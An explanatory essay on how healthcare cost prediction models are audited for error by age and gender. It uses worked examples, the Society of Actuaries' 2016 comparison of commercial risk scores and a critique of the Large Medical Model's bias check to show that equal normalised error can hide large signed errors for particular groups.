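# Auditing healthcare cost prediction models for uneven error by age and gender

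## How cost prediction models work and how their errors are measured

A healthcare cost prediction model estimates what a person's medical care will cost over some period, usually the next year. Insurers, governments and hospitals apply these models to millions of people and use the estimates to help decide how much money a health plan receives for a member, what premium an employer pays, and which patients get extra attention from a nurse. If a model underestimates costs for older people or women, for example, money and care can be directed away from them. Some developers check for this with a subgroup audit, which compares the model's error across age bands or between men and women.

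In *Introducing the Large Medical Model*, Sahu, Marriott and colleagues (2024) compared error across age and gender groups for a model that the company GenHealth.ai built from the records of about 140 million US patients. The normalised error was between 0.77 and 0.81 across age groups, 0.78 for women and 0.79 for men, and they concluded that the model showed no significant bias toward any group. The figures are close, but whether they support that conclusion depends largely on how the error measure is defined.

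### What goes into a model

Nearly all of these models start from claims data, the records of diagnoses, procedures, drugs and payments that providers send to insurers for billing. *Risk Scoring in Health Insurance* (Hileman, Mehmud and Rosenberg, 2016), a primer for the Society of Actuaries, describes the usual inputs. There are thousands of diagnosis codes, so developers group them into broader categories such as heart disease or diabetes. Drug records add information that diagnoses miss, because a patient with a chronic condition may see a doctor about it once a year but refill the prescription every month. Both kinds of record can mislead. A doctor who orders a test to rule out a disease sometimes enters that disease's code on the claim. A prescription for nadolol, a beta blocker, suggests heart trouble, but the patient may be taking it for migraine.

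Age and sex go in as well. In the simplest kind of model, a linear regression, the prediction is a sum:

predicted cost = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x marks a fact about the person (a woman in her fifties, a diabetes diagnosis), and each b is the amount of money that fact adds to or subtracts from the predicted cost. Actuaries often divide the result by the average cost and call it a risk score, so someone with a score of 0.1 has an expected cost of a tenth of the average. Newer models use more elaborate methods than a sum. The Large Medical Model, for instance, generates 64 simulated futures for each patient and averages their costs.

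Some models also use the person's costs from the previous year. This usually makes them more accurate, since the size of a bill partly reflects how severe a condition is. Hileman and colleagues point to two drawbacks. Some of last year's costs may come from something that will not recur, such as a birth or a routine operation. And where the score determines payment, a plan that spends more this year gets a higher score next year, which rewards spending in a programme meant to contain costs.

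How well a model fits depends on the timing of its data as well as on its inputs. A prospective model uses one year's records to predict the next year's cost. A concurrent model uses one year's records to explain cost in that same year, so it can use the diagnosis of a broken leg to estimate the bill for treating it. Concurrent models fit much better. In the Society of Actuaries' 2007 comparison, cited by Hileman and colleagues, they accounted for 27.4% to 49.8% of the variation in costs, against 12.9% to 21.3% for prospective models. Figures for the two kinds of model are therefore not directly comparable.

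Age and sex may add almost nothing to a model that has a full set of diagnoses from the same year as the costs, because the illnesses are already in the data. A prospective model has no record of next year's accidents and pregnancies, so it uses age and sex to estimate how likely they are.

### What the predictions are for

The largest use of cost prediction models is risk adjustment, which means paying health plans more for members with higher predicted costs. Without it, insurers would have a strong incentive to avoid sick people. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has paid private plans this way since 2004. Many state Medicaid programmes, which cover people on low incomes, and the individual and small-group markets under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 do something similar. In risk adjustment, the error that matters is the average for a group. If people with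 some trait cost an average of $2,000 a year more than the formula pays for them, a plan loses an average of $2,000 a year on each one it enrols and has a reason to make itself unattractive to them.

Actuaries can also use prospective scores to set premiums, for example by estimating what an employer's group will cost when its policy is renewed. The Affordable Care Act stopped insurers from basing individual and small-group premiums on medical history, and in those markets risk adjustment has largely replaced premium-setting as the way to match revenue to risk.

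Hospitals and insurers also use the scores to choose patients for extra care, typically those with the highest predicted costs, so only the ranking matters. A model that predicted exactly half of everyone's cost would select the same patients as one that predicted costs correctly, but payments based on its predictions would be far too low. For this reason, Hileman and Steele (2016) argue in *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models*, a comparison of more than 40 models for the Society of Actuaries, that users should judge a model by a measure that fits their intended use.

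### Most people cost little and a few cost a great deal

Irvin, Kondrich and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating machine learning and social determinants of health indicators into prospective risk*, tested their models on a held-out set of 117,616 privately insured US adults. Their mean cost for 2017 was $6,677, and the median was $855, about an eighth of the mean. Three-quarters of the members cost $3,847 or less, and around 17.7% cost nothing. These figures were calculated with each person's cost capped at $400,000. Without the cap, the mean rises to $6,868 and the median is unchanged.

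Spending is similarly concentrated in the country as a whole. In 2022, mean spending was $6,765 per person, but half of all people had expenses under $1,361, according to federal survey figures in *Concentration of Healthcare Expenditures and Selected Characteristics of People with High Expenses* (Hernandez-Viver and Mitchell, 2025). The 1% of people with the highest expenses accounted for 21.7% of spending, and the half with the lowest accounted for 2.8%. In 2023, 5% of people accounted for nearly half of all spending, according to KFF's *How Do Health Expenditures Vary Across the Population?* (2026). Half the population used little or no care that year, according to the Employee Benefit Research Institute's *Most Insured Individuals Use Relatively Little Health Care* (2026).

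Healthcare costs tend to rise with age. In the 2022 figures, people aged 65 and over made up 18.1% of the population but 40.5% of those in the top 5% by cost, while children under 18 made up 21.6% of the population but only 4.9% of that top group. Average costs can therefore differ greatly between the age bands in an audit, which matters when auditors divide an error by an average cost.

### The measures, worked through on six patients

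The table below gives a year's costs and one model's predictions for six invented patients, grouped into women and men. Studies of this kind take these groups from a single field in the insurer's records, with the values male and female. Irvin and colleagues call this field sex, Sahu and colleagues call it gender, and Hileman and Steele use both words. An audit "by gender" uses that field, so it can't show how large the errors are for people whose gender differs from the entry.

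| Patient | Actual cost ($) | Predicted cost ($) | Signed error ($) | Absolute error ($) | Squared error (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 0 | 2,000 | +2,000 | 2,000 | 4 |
| Woman B | 1,000 | 5,000 | +4,000 | 4,000 | 16 |
| Woman C | 23,000 | 11,000 | −12,000 | 12,000 | 144 |
| Man D | 500 | 3,000 | +2,500 | 2,500 | 6.25 |
| Man E | 1,000 | 6,000 | +5,000 | 5,000 | 25 |
| Man F | 10,500 | 9,000 | −1,500 | 1,500 | 2.25 |
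| Mean | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 4,500 | 32.9 |

Write yᵢ for the actual cost of person i, pᵢ for the predicted cost, n for the number of people and ȳ for their mean actual cost. The signed error is pᵢ − yᵢ, so a negative value means that the model predicted too little. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the sign and takes the average:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − yᵢ|

For the six patients this is $4,500. The normalised mean absolute error (NMAE) divides by the average actual cost:

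NMAE = MAE / ȳ

In this example, the NMAE is 4,500 / 6,000 = 0.75, which papers often print as a percentage. Hileman and Steele rescale all costs and scores to average 1.0, so the figure they call MAE is already an NMAE. In a subgroup audit, ȳ could mean either the group's own average or everyone's, and the choice can greatly change the result.

Two further measures keep the direction of the error. They describe groups, and on a single person they would be close to meaningless:

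predictive ratio = mean predicted cost / mean actual cost

net compensation = mean predicted cost − mean actual cost

A predictive ratio below 1 means the model underpredicts the group's costs. Net compensation, which is the group's mean signed error, expresses the same gap in money. According to Hileman and colleagues, predictive ratios became popular during the 1990s US debates over Medicare payment, partly because the usual measure of fit gave such low values that supporters of risk adjustment needed a more persuasive measure to show legislators.

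Papers don't all calculate the ratio the same way, which matters when comparing their results. Hileman and Steele divide predicted cost by actual cost, as above. Irvin and colleagues divide actual cost by predicted cost, so a value above 1 in their tables means underprediction. A group with a ratio of 0.75 under the first convention has a ratio of 1.33 under the second.

The usual measure of fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in actual costs that the predictions account for:

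R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

The denominator is the sum of squared errors from predicting the average cost for everyone. R² is 0 for a model that is equally accurate by this measure, 1 for a perfect model, and negative for a model that does worse. For the six patients, the model's squared errors sum to 197.5 million and the denominator is 425.5 million, so R² is 0.54.

Splitting the same six people into women and men gives this:

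| Measure | All six | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean actual cost | $6,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| Mean predicted cost | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| MAE | $4,500 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| NMAE, group's own average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| NMAE, everyone's average | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Predictive ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Net compensation | $0 | −$2,000 | +$2,000 |
| R² | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

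I chose these numbers for illustration. When each group's error is divided by that group's own average cost, the NMAE is the same for women and men, and an auditor who looked only at that row would report no bias. Yet a health plan paid according to this model's predictions would lose an average of $2,000 per woman and gain an average of $2,000 per man. When the errors are instead divided by the average cost for everyone, the NMAE is twice as large for women as for men.

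A group's NMAE limits how far its predictive ratio can be from 1. The mean signed error cannexceed the mean absolute error in size, and dividing both by the group's average cost shows that the predictive ratio can differ from 1 by at most the NMAE. This limit is too loose to be useful for most purposes, since an NMAE of 0.75 allows any predictive ratio from 0.25 to 1.75.

R² also needs care because it squares the errors, which lets a few expensive people dominate it. Woman C accounts for 44% of the total absolute error in the table and 73% of the squared error. R² can differ from the squared correlation between predicted and actual costs, although some papers treat them as the same and Hileman and Steele call them mathematically equivalent. They are equal for an ordinary least-squares regression with an intercept on the data used to fit it. On new data they can differ widely, because correlation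 doesn't penalize predictions for being all too high or too spread out. The six patients have a squared correlation of 0.81 and an R² of 0.54. Sahu and colleagues report a larger gap for a US government formula, which had a squared correlation of 0.134 and an R² of −0.343 on the same people.

### The zero benchmark

A model that predicts a cost of zero for everyone has an NMAE of 1 on any dataset. Because costs are not negative, each person's absolute error |0 − yᵢ| equals their actual cost yᵢ. The MAE therefore equals the mean actual cost, and the NMAE is the MAE divided by that mean.

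Predicting zero cost for everyone gives an NMAE of 1, so an NMAE of 0.78 means that the model's absolute error is 22% smaller than the error from that prediction. Even respectable models can have an NMAE above 1. Irvin and colleagues' linear regression had an MAE of $6,992, above the test-set mean cost of $6,677. Among the 23 prospective models that Hileman and Steele tested, NMAE ranged from 91.2% to 109.2% before any cap on costs, and nine models were over 100%.

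The all-zero model also has an NMAE of 1.00 for children, people over 65, women and men, because its average error in each group equals that group's average cost. It would therefore get a perfect result in an audit that looked for equal NMAE, even though it underpredicts every group's cost by 100%.

### Why absolute error favours low predictions

How can a serious model lose to a column of zeros? The reason is that MAE and squared error have different best answers.

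When people look alike in the data, a model has to give them all the same prediction, c. Their total absolute error is smallest when c is their median cost, and their total squared error is smallest when c is their mean cost. Raising c slightly reduces the absolute error for everyone whose cost is above c and increases it by the same amount for everyone whose cost is below c, so the total falls as long as more people are above c than below it. For squared error, the slope of Σ(yᵢ − c)² with respect to c is −2Σ(yᵢ − c), where yᵢ is each person's cost. The slope is zero only when the differences cancel out, which happens when c is the mean.

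If costs were symmetric around the middle, the two answers would coincide. With healthcare costs they are far apart, as the six patients show when everyone gets the same prediction:

| Prediction for everyone | NMAE | R² | Predictive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | −0.51 | 0.00 |
| Median ($1,000) | 0.92 | −0.35 | 0.17 |
| Mean ($6,000) | 1.19 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Of the three, only the mean covers the total bill, but it has the worst NMAE, worse even than zero. The best NMAE belongs to the median, which covers a sixth of the bill. In Irvin and colleagues' test set, paying a plan the median of $855 per member would cover about 13% of the members' costs.

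A real model gives different people different predictions, but the same pull operates within each set of similar people. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, demonstrates its strength by simulating a volatile asset price, another quantity with a long upper tail. One forecaster knows the process that generates the data and always predicts the true expected value. Another always predicts 0.05, roughly a twentieth of the long-run average. Over 100,000 forecasts, the second has a slightly lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, but the informed forecaster has a much lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. The forecast that minimises expected absolute error in this simulation is 45.5% of the expected value, and its mean absolute error is 0.86. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should either name the error measure in advance or name the quantity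 they want, such as the mean or the median, and then use an error measure which that quantity minimises. When predictions are used to set payments to health plans, the quantity is clearly the mean, because the payments have to add up to the cost of care.

A single bad prediction can greatly worsen squared error and R². Hileman and Steele tested a machine-learning model on a million people and got an R² of 1.3%, far below the commercial models with the same types of input, because the model had predicted more than $37 million for one person whose actual cost was $267,000. Without that person, R² rose to 19.7%. The same mistake adds only about $37 to the mean absolute error (MAE), because it is averaged over a million people. The model did very well on MAE, with 68.4%, while no commercial prospective model got below 91%.

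If an auditor first rescales the predictions so that their average matches the average actual cost, as Hileman and Steele do, a model can no longer lower its MAE by predicting too little overall. But rescaling corrects only the total. The six patients' predictions already match the total exactly, and those for the women are still $2,000 too low.

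## The Society of Actuaries' 2016 comparison of commercial risk scores

Later developers of cost prediction models have used the 2016 comparison by Hileman and Steele as a benchmark. Sahu and colleagues compare the Large Medical Model's results with it. *Medical Concept Representation Learning from Claims Data and Application to Health Plan* (2019), which describes another model learned from claims, scales costs the same way and includes a commercial baseline that closely resembles one of the models in the comparison. In a press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet, *Milliman Advanced Risk Adjustment Software Tops the Competition in Risk Scoring Study*, the consulting firm Milliman claimed that its software performed best overall among concurrent models. Hileman and Steele warn against reading their figures as an authoritative ranking.

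The study also reports each model's predictive ratio for men and women in separate age bands, so readers can see which groups' costs a model overpredicts or underpredicts.

### The models and the million people

Hileman and Steele count 23 prospective and 19 concurrent models, although their results tables list only 16 concurrent ones. They group the models by whether the inputs are diagnoses, prescription drugs, both, or both plus the previous year's costs.

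The data came from MarketScan, a Truven Health Analytics claims database that covers nearly 50 million people. Prospective models used 2012 records to predict 2013 costs, while concurrent models used 2013 records to estimate costs in the same year. Before sampling, Hileman and Steele excluded people without prescription drug data (about 22% of the potential sample), people with any service that the insurer pays for through a fixed fee per member (6%), and people enrolled for less than 12 months of 2012 (39%). These categories overlap, and together they removed 53% of the MarketScan population. They then drew one million people at random from the rest, having found that the average score and R-squared were stable at that sample size.

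The 12-month rule removed most newborns, along with anyone who joined, left or died during 2012. The results therefore describe people with fairly stable insurance. They also exclude people over 64, so they don't show how well a model predicts costs for older people.

Several vendors, including Truven, had built their models from MarketScan data, which may have given those models an advantage in the comparison. Hileman and Steele say they would have preferred an independent dataset but couldn't find one rich enough.

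Vendors' scores come in different units, so Hileman and Steele rescaled all scores and costs to average 1.0. Their MAE is therefore an NMAE whose denominator is the average cost across everyone. After rescaling, a model that predicts too much for one group must predict too little for another.

### Accuracy for individuals

The table gives results for 13 of the 23 prospective models, with the weights their vendors supplied and no cap on costs.

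| Model (developer) | Inputs | R² | NMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDPS (University of California, San Diego) | Diagnoses | 9.1% | 109.2% |
| ACG (Johns Hopkins University) | Diagnoses | 16.2% | 100.7% |
| Wakely | Diagnoses | 17.0% | 100.5% |
| DxCG (Verisk) | Diagnoses | 18.6% | 98.9% |
| Impact Pro (Optum) | Diagnoses | 18.9% | 98.2% |
| MARA (Milliman) | Diagnoses | 20.1% | 97.3% |
| Truven | Diagnoses | 20.7% | 96.4% |
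| MARA | Drugs | 15.1% | 99.8% |
| CRG (3M) | Diagnoses, drugs | 17.0% | 99.6% |
| MARA | Diagnoses, drugs | 22.0% | 93.3% |
| SCIO | Diagnoses, drugs, prior costs | 15.1% | 95.8% |
| DxCG | Diagnoses, drugs, prior costs | 23.8% | 91.2% |
| MARA | Diagnoses, drugs, prior costs | 24.8% | 91.8% |

More data improves the predictions, as the four MARA rows show, but even the best model leaves three-quarters of the variation in costs unexplained. Hileman and Steele also combined the vendors' scores in a weighted blend of four models, which reached an R-squared of 26.4% and an NMAE of 90.3%. This was only slightly better than the best single model, which suggests that the vendors were already extracting most of what their methods could from these inputs.

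CDPS comes last for an understandable reason: its developers built it for Medicaid, whose members differ a good deal from people with commercial insurance.

The two measures can rank models differently. SCIO's R-squared is well below that of Truven's diagnosis-only model, yet its NMAE is slightly better. Capping each person's cost at $250,000, which fewer than one person in a thousand reached, raises Truven's R-squared from 20.7% to 26.4% but improves its NMAE only from 96.4% to 94.0%.

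Hileman and Steele calculated these figures only for the whole sample. They give no MAE by gender or age band, so their study has nothing directly comparable to the normalised errors by group that Sahu and colleagues report.

### Who the models overpredicted and underpredicted

The study uses predictive ratios for age and sex. The next table shows one version of each vendor's prospective model, with costs capped at $250,000. All are diagnosis-only models except CRG, which adds drugs, and SCIO, which adds drugs and prior costs. The NMAE column covers the whole sample under the same cap.

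| Model | NMAE | Children 0–6 | Children 7–18 | Men 19–44 | Men 45–64 | Women 19–44 | Women 45–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACG | 98.7% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| CDPS | 107.5% | 2.12 | 2.26 | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| DxCG | 96.9% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Impact Pro | 96.2% | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| MARA | 95.3% | 1.06 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
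| Truven | 94.0% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wakely | 98.6% | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CRG | 97.6% | 1.39 | 1.13 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| SCIO | 93.5% | 1.23 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

SCIO and Truven have almost the same NMAE. But Truven's predictions are within 4% of actual cost in all six groups, while SCIO's are 12% too low for men aged 45 to 64 and more than 20% too high for young children. Nothing in the NMAE column would lead a buyer to expect that. Truven's close fit does need some discounting, because the company built the model from MarketScan data. (DxCG's developers also used MarketScan, according to the society's previous comparison, Winkelman and Mehmud (2007), in *A Comparative Analysis of Claims-Based Tools for Health Risk Assessment*, and DxCG still underpredicts children by 11% to 13%.)

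The models' predictions differ most for children. CDPS predicts more than twice their actual cost. Hileman and Steele attribute this to the model's Medicaid origins, since children who qualify for Medicaid have costly conditions more often. After rescaling, the excess for children lowers the predictions for other groups, and those for adults aged 45 to 64 fall to about three-quarters of actual cost. Hileman and Steele write that Impact Pro underestimates children's costs, but their table mostly shows the opposite. The diagnosis-only version's predictions are 16% and 8% too high, and those of the version that also uses drug data are almost exactly right.

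Hileman and Steele see no strong pattern of bias among adults, apart from some underprediction of women under 45. In the prospective results, 14 of the 23 models have a ratio below 1 for these women. More of the models, 18 of the 23, have a ratio above 1 for men in the same age range, but Hileman and Steele don't comment on this overprediction. The error for young women tends to be smaller in models that use drug data, and they suggest that contraceptive prescriptions may carry information that diagnoses miss. ACG's ratio for young women rises from 0.89 to 0.93 when it uses drugs as well as diagnoses.

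Wide age bands can hide large errors. CDPS looks tolerable for women aged 19 to 44, with a ratio of 0.93, but the appendix splits that band more finely. The ratio is 2.22 for women aged 19 to 22 and between 0.73 and 0.74 in every band from 25 to 44. For ACG, the shortfall is about 21% for women between 25 and 34, roughly twice the figure for the whole band. Those are common ages for having children, so births that the previous year's records gave no sign of may be part of the explanation, though the study doesn't test this. CRG has an abrupt step in its predictions for men, from a ratio of 0.68 at ages 40 to 44 to 1.12 at ages 45 to 49. (Hileman and Steele tested a pre-release version of CRG, so the final product may have behaved differently.)

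Errors can also cancel when an auditor looks at age and sex separately. The combined ratio for men and women is the average of their separate ratios, weighted by each sex's share of actual cost. If women accounted for 60% of the costs of people aged 19 to 44, the combined ratio for that age range would be 0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 1.09 = 0.97 for ACG and 0.6 × 1.12 + 0.4 × 0.74 = 0.97 for CRG. An auditor who checked only age would see two similar and fairly accurate models, although ACG underpredicts the women's costs by 11% and CRG underpredicts the men's by 26%.

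The study gives no margins of error for the age and sex ratios, but another of its tests gives a rough idea of how much they could vary by chance. Hileman and Steele drew 1,000 random groups of 10,000 people and compared predicted with actual average cost in each. With prospective models and no cap on costs, the error exceeded about 7% in one group in twenty. Some of the narrow bands in the appendix contain only about 10,000 people, so a gap of a few percent there could easily be chance. The six groups in the table have roughly 70,000 to 200,000 people each, and because chance errors shrink with the square root of group size, the equivalent figure for them would be 2% or 3%. Many of the small departures from 1 in the table could therefore be noise, but the large ones for CDPS, CRG, SCIO and ACG almost certainly aren't.

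### Recalibration

A vendor's weights reflect the people whose data it used, and a model may do badly on a new population just because those people were different. To allow for this, Hileman and Steele adjusted most of the models to MarketScan, using a separate sample of one million records. They took what each model got wrong and ran a regression to explain it:

actual − predicted = Σ αᵍ × (age-gender band g) + Σ βᵏ × (condition k)

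Each α is a correction for everyone in one age-gender band, and each β is a correction for everyone with one condition. The new score is the old score plus these corrections.

The method comes from Winkelman and Mehmud. Its main advantage is that it works even when the vendor keeps the model's details secret, whereas a complete refit requires a full list of the model's variables. In *A Comparison of Risk Scoring Recalibration Methods*, Hileman (2015) compared the two approaches on CDPS, which is fully transparent. On a test sample of just under 700,000 adults, both raised the R-squared from 11.24% with the original weights to 13.70%.

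In the 2016 study, recalibration raised the R-squared of the diagnosis-only CDPS model from 9.1% to 14.7% and cut its NMAE from 109.2% to 104.0%. Most other models changed by about a point or less, and a few got slightly worse. Hileman and Steele ran out of time to recalibrate Impact Pro. For CRG, which puts each person in a single category, they replaced the category weights with average costs. They corrected the resulting figures on 28 October 2016.

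The effect on the age and sex ratios would be more interesting here, but the study doesn't report it. All its published ratios use the vendors' original weights. The algebra does give a good idea of what to expect. Least squares chooses each α so that the remaining errors in that age-gender band add up to zero:

Σ (actual − new prediction) = 0, summed over everyone in the band

Total predicted cost then equals total actual cost in every band, so every age-gender ratio is exactly 1 on the data used for the regression. The ratios could differ from 1 in the test sample because its million people are different, and because Hileman and Steele, like Winkelman and Mehmud, shrank each correction according to its p-value, the probability of getting a coefficient at least that large by chance if the true value were zero. They multiplied each correction by (1 − p)^5.95, which keeps 94% of a correction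 with a p-value of 0.01 and under 2% of one with a p-value of 0.5. With a million records, a large gap for a whole age band should have a tiny p-value, so its correction should barely shrink. The ratios therefore probably moved close to 1 for the models that went through this regression, but nobody can confirm that from the published tables.

William Gilmore, an actuary at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Mississippi, had raised this problem during the 2007 study. He noticed that a model's average prediction matched average cost overall but not for men and women separately. Winkelman and Mehmud confirmed this and called the differences small but material. They attributed the differences to models usually giving a condition one weight for everybody, even if it costs more to treat in one sex or age group. They were unable to test a demographic correction, but expected it to improve the usual accuracy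 measures only very slightly.

### Why R-squared isn't enough

That expectation is easy to check with rough numbers. Adding a constant to a group's predictions to remove an average error of b reduces the group's mean squared error by b². Suppose that women aged 19 to 44 are 20% of the population and cost about the average, and that a model underpredicts their costs by 11%. If the standard deviation of costs is three times the mean, the variance is 9 in units where average cost is 1. Correcting the whole error then raises R-squared by 0.2 × 0.11² / 9, or about 0.03 percentage points. Rounding in an R-squared table would hide that change, though the correction could matter a great deal to a health plan with many young women.

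Hileman and Steele object to relying on R-squared for a different reason, its sensitivity to extreme cases. They split the million people into ten random subsets, and their machine-learning model had an R-squared between 15.0% and 30.4% in nine of them. In the tenth, which included a person whose predicted cost was $37 million, it was 0.5%. They traced the model's low overall score to that one prediction. The same model was better than any of the vendors' prospective models at identifying the most expensive 1% of people. They also cite Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with identical correlations that look very different on a graph.

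MAE is less sensitive to outliers, but it also doesn't show whether a model overpredicts or underpredicts costs for particular groups. Testing a model on random groups doesn't show this either. In random groups of 10,000, the average error of the prospective models ranged only from 2.8% to 3.1%, and CDPS was barely worse than the best. Each random group has about the same mix of children and adults, so CDPS's overprediction for children and underprediction for older adults cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out for an insurer whose members were mostly families with young children.

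Predictive ratios alone would be just as misleading. Hileman and Steele built a baseline for the concurrent models that assigns each person the average cost for their age and sex. If those averages come from the same people the baseline is tested on, its predictive ratio is 1 in every age-sex group by construction. Yet its prediction differed from actual cost by no more than a quarter of the average cost for only 14.3% of people, compared with 43.4% to 61.0% for the diagnosis-only models. The baseline predicts the same cost for a healthy 50-year-old woman as for one with cancer, so a plan paid according to its predictions would have a strong financial incentive to prefer the healthy woman.

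## The Large Medical Model's check of error by age and gender

Sahu and colleagues tested the Large Medical Model with two measures from the Society of Actuaries' 2016 comparison, R-squared and NMAE, but left out the comparison's predictive ratios. Their check for bias by age and gender therefore uses only NMAE. How much bias this check can reveal depends partly on how the model predicts costs and partly on whether those predictions add up to the right total.

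### From a medical history to a predicted cost

GenHealth.ai is a Boston start-up that sells to insurers. Ricky Sahu and two former colleagues spun it out of the health data company 1upHealth in 2023, according to Axios' *GenHealth AI seeds $13M for payer-facing medical models* (2023).

The company's Large Medical Model is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. It learns to predict the next event in a patient's insurance record, much as a chatbot's network learns to predict the next piece of a text. Each record becomes a sequence of codes for diagnoses, procedures, drugs, places of treatment and costs, along with demographic facts and the timing of events. Codes keep the sequences short. The developers count 13 tokens (the small units a language model reads) for the full name of one breast cancer diagnosis, but one to four for its billing code, C50.919.

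The records run from 2016 to 2022, with roughly equal shares from commercial insurance, Medicare and Medicaid. Sahu and colleagues trained the model on 95% of the 140 million patients and kept the rest for validation and testing.

To predict a patient's cost for the following year, the model simulates that year 64 times and averages the total costs. Each simulation starts from the patient's history. The model draws the next event at random, with more likely events drawn more often, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the year ends. Sahu and colleagues give an example with five simulated futures, in which three cost $1, one costs $2 and one costs nothing, so the predicted cost would be $1.

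If the simulated futures are realistic, the median of the 64 bills would usually have a lower NMAE than their average, but payments and premiums have to be based on the average.

The simulation adds a little random noise. The standard error of an average of 64 futures is an eighth of their standard deviation. If the simulated futures vary as much as real ones do, the noise raises the model's squared error by about 1/64 and lowers its R-squared by roughly one percentage point. The noise almost disappears when averaged over a group of thousands of people, so it can't explain why a whole group's predictions would be too low.

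The way the model draws events could. Developers of generative models often stop them from choosing very unlikely continuations, which makes text more coherent. In a medical simulation, the same setting would remove some of the rare and expensive events that account for much of the average cost. Sahu and colleagues describe their method only as non-deterministic, so there is no way to tell whether this happened. It is a good reason to check the average, though, and one that applies to later models of the same type. (Comet, the model in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), also predicts by simulating patients' futures, across 78 tasks that include diagnosis and healthcare operations.)

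### The test on 50,000 people

Sahu and colleagues tested the model's cost predictions on 50,000 people with commercial insurance, using 2017 records to predict 2018 costs. They applied the same exclusion rules as the 2016 study. The model's NMAE was 78.3% and its R-squared was 25.3%. Among the vendors' prospective models in 2016, the lowest NMAE was 91.2% and the highest R-squared was 24.8%.

The paper's headline improvement of 14.1% is the 12.9-percentage-point gap in NMAE divided by 91.2%. R-squared rises by only half a percentage point, which means very little in a sample of 50,000, a twentieth the size of Hileman and Steele's.

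A gap of 12.9 points in NMAE is much harder to attribute to chance. The comparison is still between different people in different years, because the vendors' figures come from the 2016 study and Sahu and colleagues did not run those models on their own sample. They show that the two samples have similar age and gender distributions, with theirs slightly older. But NMAE depends on how skewed the costs are, which can differ even between samples with the same age distribution, so some of the improvement may come from the people in the sample rather than the model.

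The model's training data run to 2022, which may also have made its predictions more accurate. The test patients were probably not in the training data, since the developers describe making predictions for patients in a validation set. But the model could have learned 2018 prices and treatments from other patients' records from that year. An insurer setting premiums for next year has no records from that year to train on.

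HHS-HCC, which the US government uses for risk adjustment in the individual and small-group markets, was the only established formula run on the same 50,000 people. Its NMAE was high, at 122.8%, but it is a concurrent model, meaning that it uses diagnoses from the same year as the costs it predicts. It also predicts what a plan will pay after the patient's share rather than the full cost of care. In the 2016 study, which gave it same-year diagnoses, its NMAE was 86.8% and its R-squared was 41.3%. Sahu and colleagues do not state which year's diagnoses they used, so they may have used it to predict the following year's costs, which it was not designed to do.

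There is also an arithmetic problem. Sahu and colleagues write that the average cost in their sample was $6,097, and that their model would be $972 closer to the actual cost, on average, than the best model from 2016. The gap in NMAE gives a smaller figure:

(0.912 − 0.783) × $6,097 ≈ $787

Taking 14.1% of the average cost instead gives $860, which doesn't explain the $972 either. The figure appears in the September 2024 version. Sahu and colleagues revised the paper that December and kept the 14.1% in the abstract. The correct $787 would still be a large gain if the vendor's NMAE carried over to the new sample, but nobody has tested whether it does.

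### Were the predictions right on average?

Sahu and colleagues give no average predicted cost for the 50,000 people, which would have settled whether the model predicts too little or too much overall. They do report two figures that bear on it. The model's R-squared is 0.253, and the squared correlation between its predictions and the actual costs is 0.282. The exact relationship between the two is:

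R² = r² − (r − s)² − b²

Here r is the correlation, s is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the actual costs, and b is the average signed error, also divided by the standard deviation of the actual costs. Both subtracted terms are zero when the predictions have the right average and the ideal spread. For this model they add up to 0.282 − 0.253 = 0.029.

That sounds negligible, but it leaves room for a large error in the total. Suppose that the standard deviation of costs is three times the average, and take a model whose predictions are right in both level and spread, with a squared correlation of 0.282. Now multiply every prediction by k. The correlation doesn't change, s becomes k × r, and b becomes (k − 1)/3. The loss in R-squared is then:

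(1 − k)² × (0.282 + 1/9)

This equals 0.029 when k is about 0.73 or 1.27. The reported figures would therefore result if every prediction were 27% too low or 27% too high. They would also result if the total were exactly right but the predictions were too spread out or too bunched together. Hileman and Steele rescaled the predictions to match the average cost, but Sahu and colleagues do not mention doing so.

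Predicting too little would also fit the results. The Large Medical Model has about the same R-squared as the best vendor models and a far lower NMAE, and lowering predictions towards the median can produce that combination. Better information about patients could also lower NMAE, but it would probably raise R-squared as well. On the level of predictions, the paper reports only that predicted and actual costs agree well in the low and middle percentiles and diverge in the highest. Sahu and colleagues do not say whether the predictions there are too high or too low. Since the highest percentiles account for so much of the spending, a shortfall there would pull down the predicted total.

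### What the audit reports

The audit consists of a chart and a sentence. NMAE ranged from 0.77 to 0.81 across age groups and was 0.78 for females and 0.79 for males. Sahu and colleagues conclude that the model "does not exhibit significant bias toward any particular group", and later add that it maintains equity across demographic groups.

The paper's text does not state whether each group's error was divided by the group's own average cost or by everyone's. The paper gives no confidence intervals or statistical test, so "significant" can't have its statistical meaning. With costs this skewed, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.01 between women and men. The paper also reports no signed errors, no figures for women and men within the same age band, and no results by race or income.

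The audit covers a narrower age range than the training data. The model was trained on patients of all ages, including some over 100, but the cost test covers commercially insured patients and follows the 2016 study, which included nobody over 64. About two-thirds of the training patients were on Medicare or Medicaid, and the audit does not include people on either.

Of all these omissions, the signed errors matter most, because equal NMAE is compatible with very unequal treatment.

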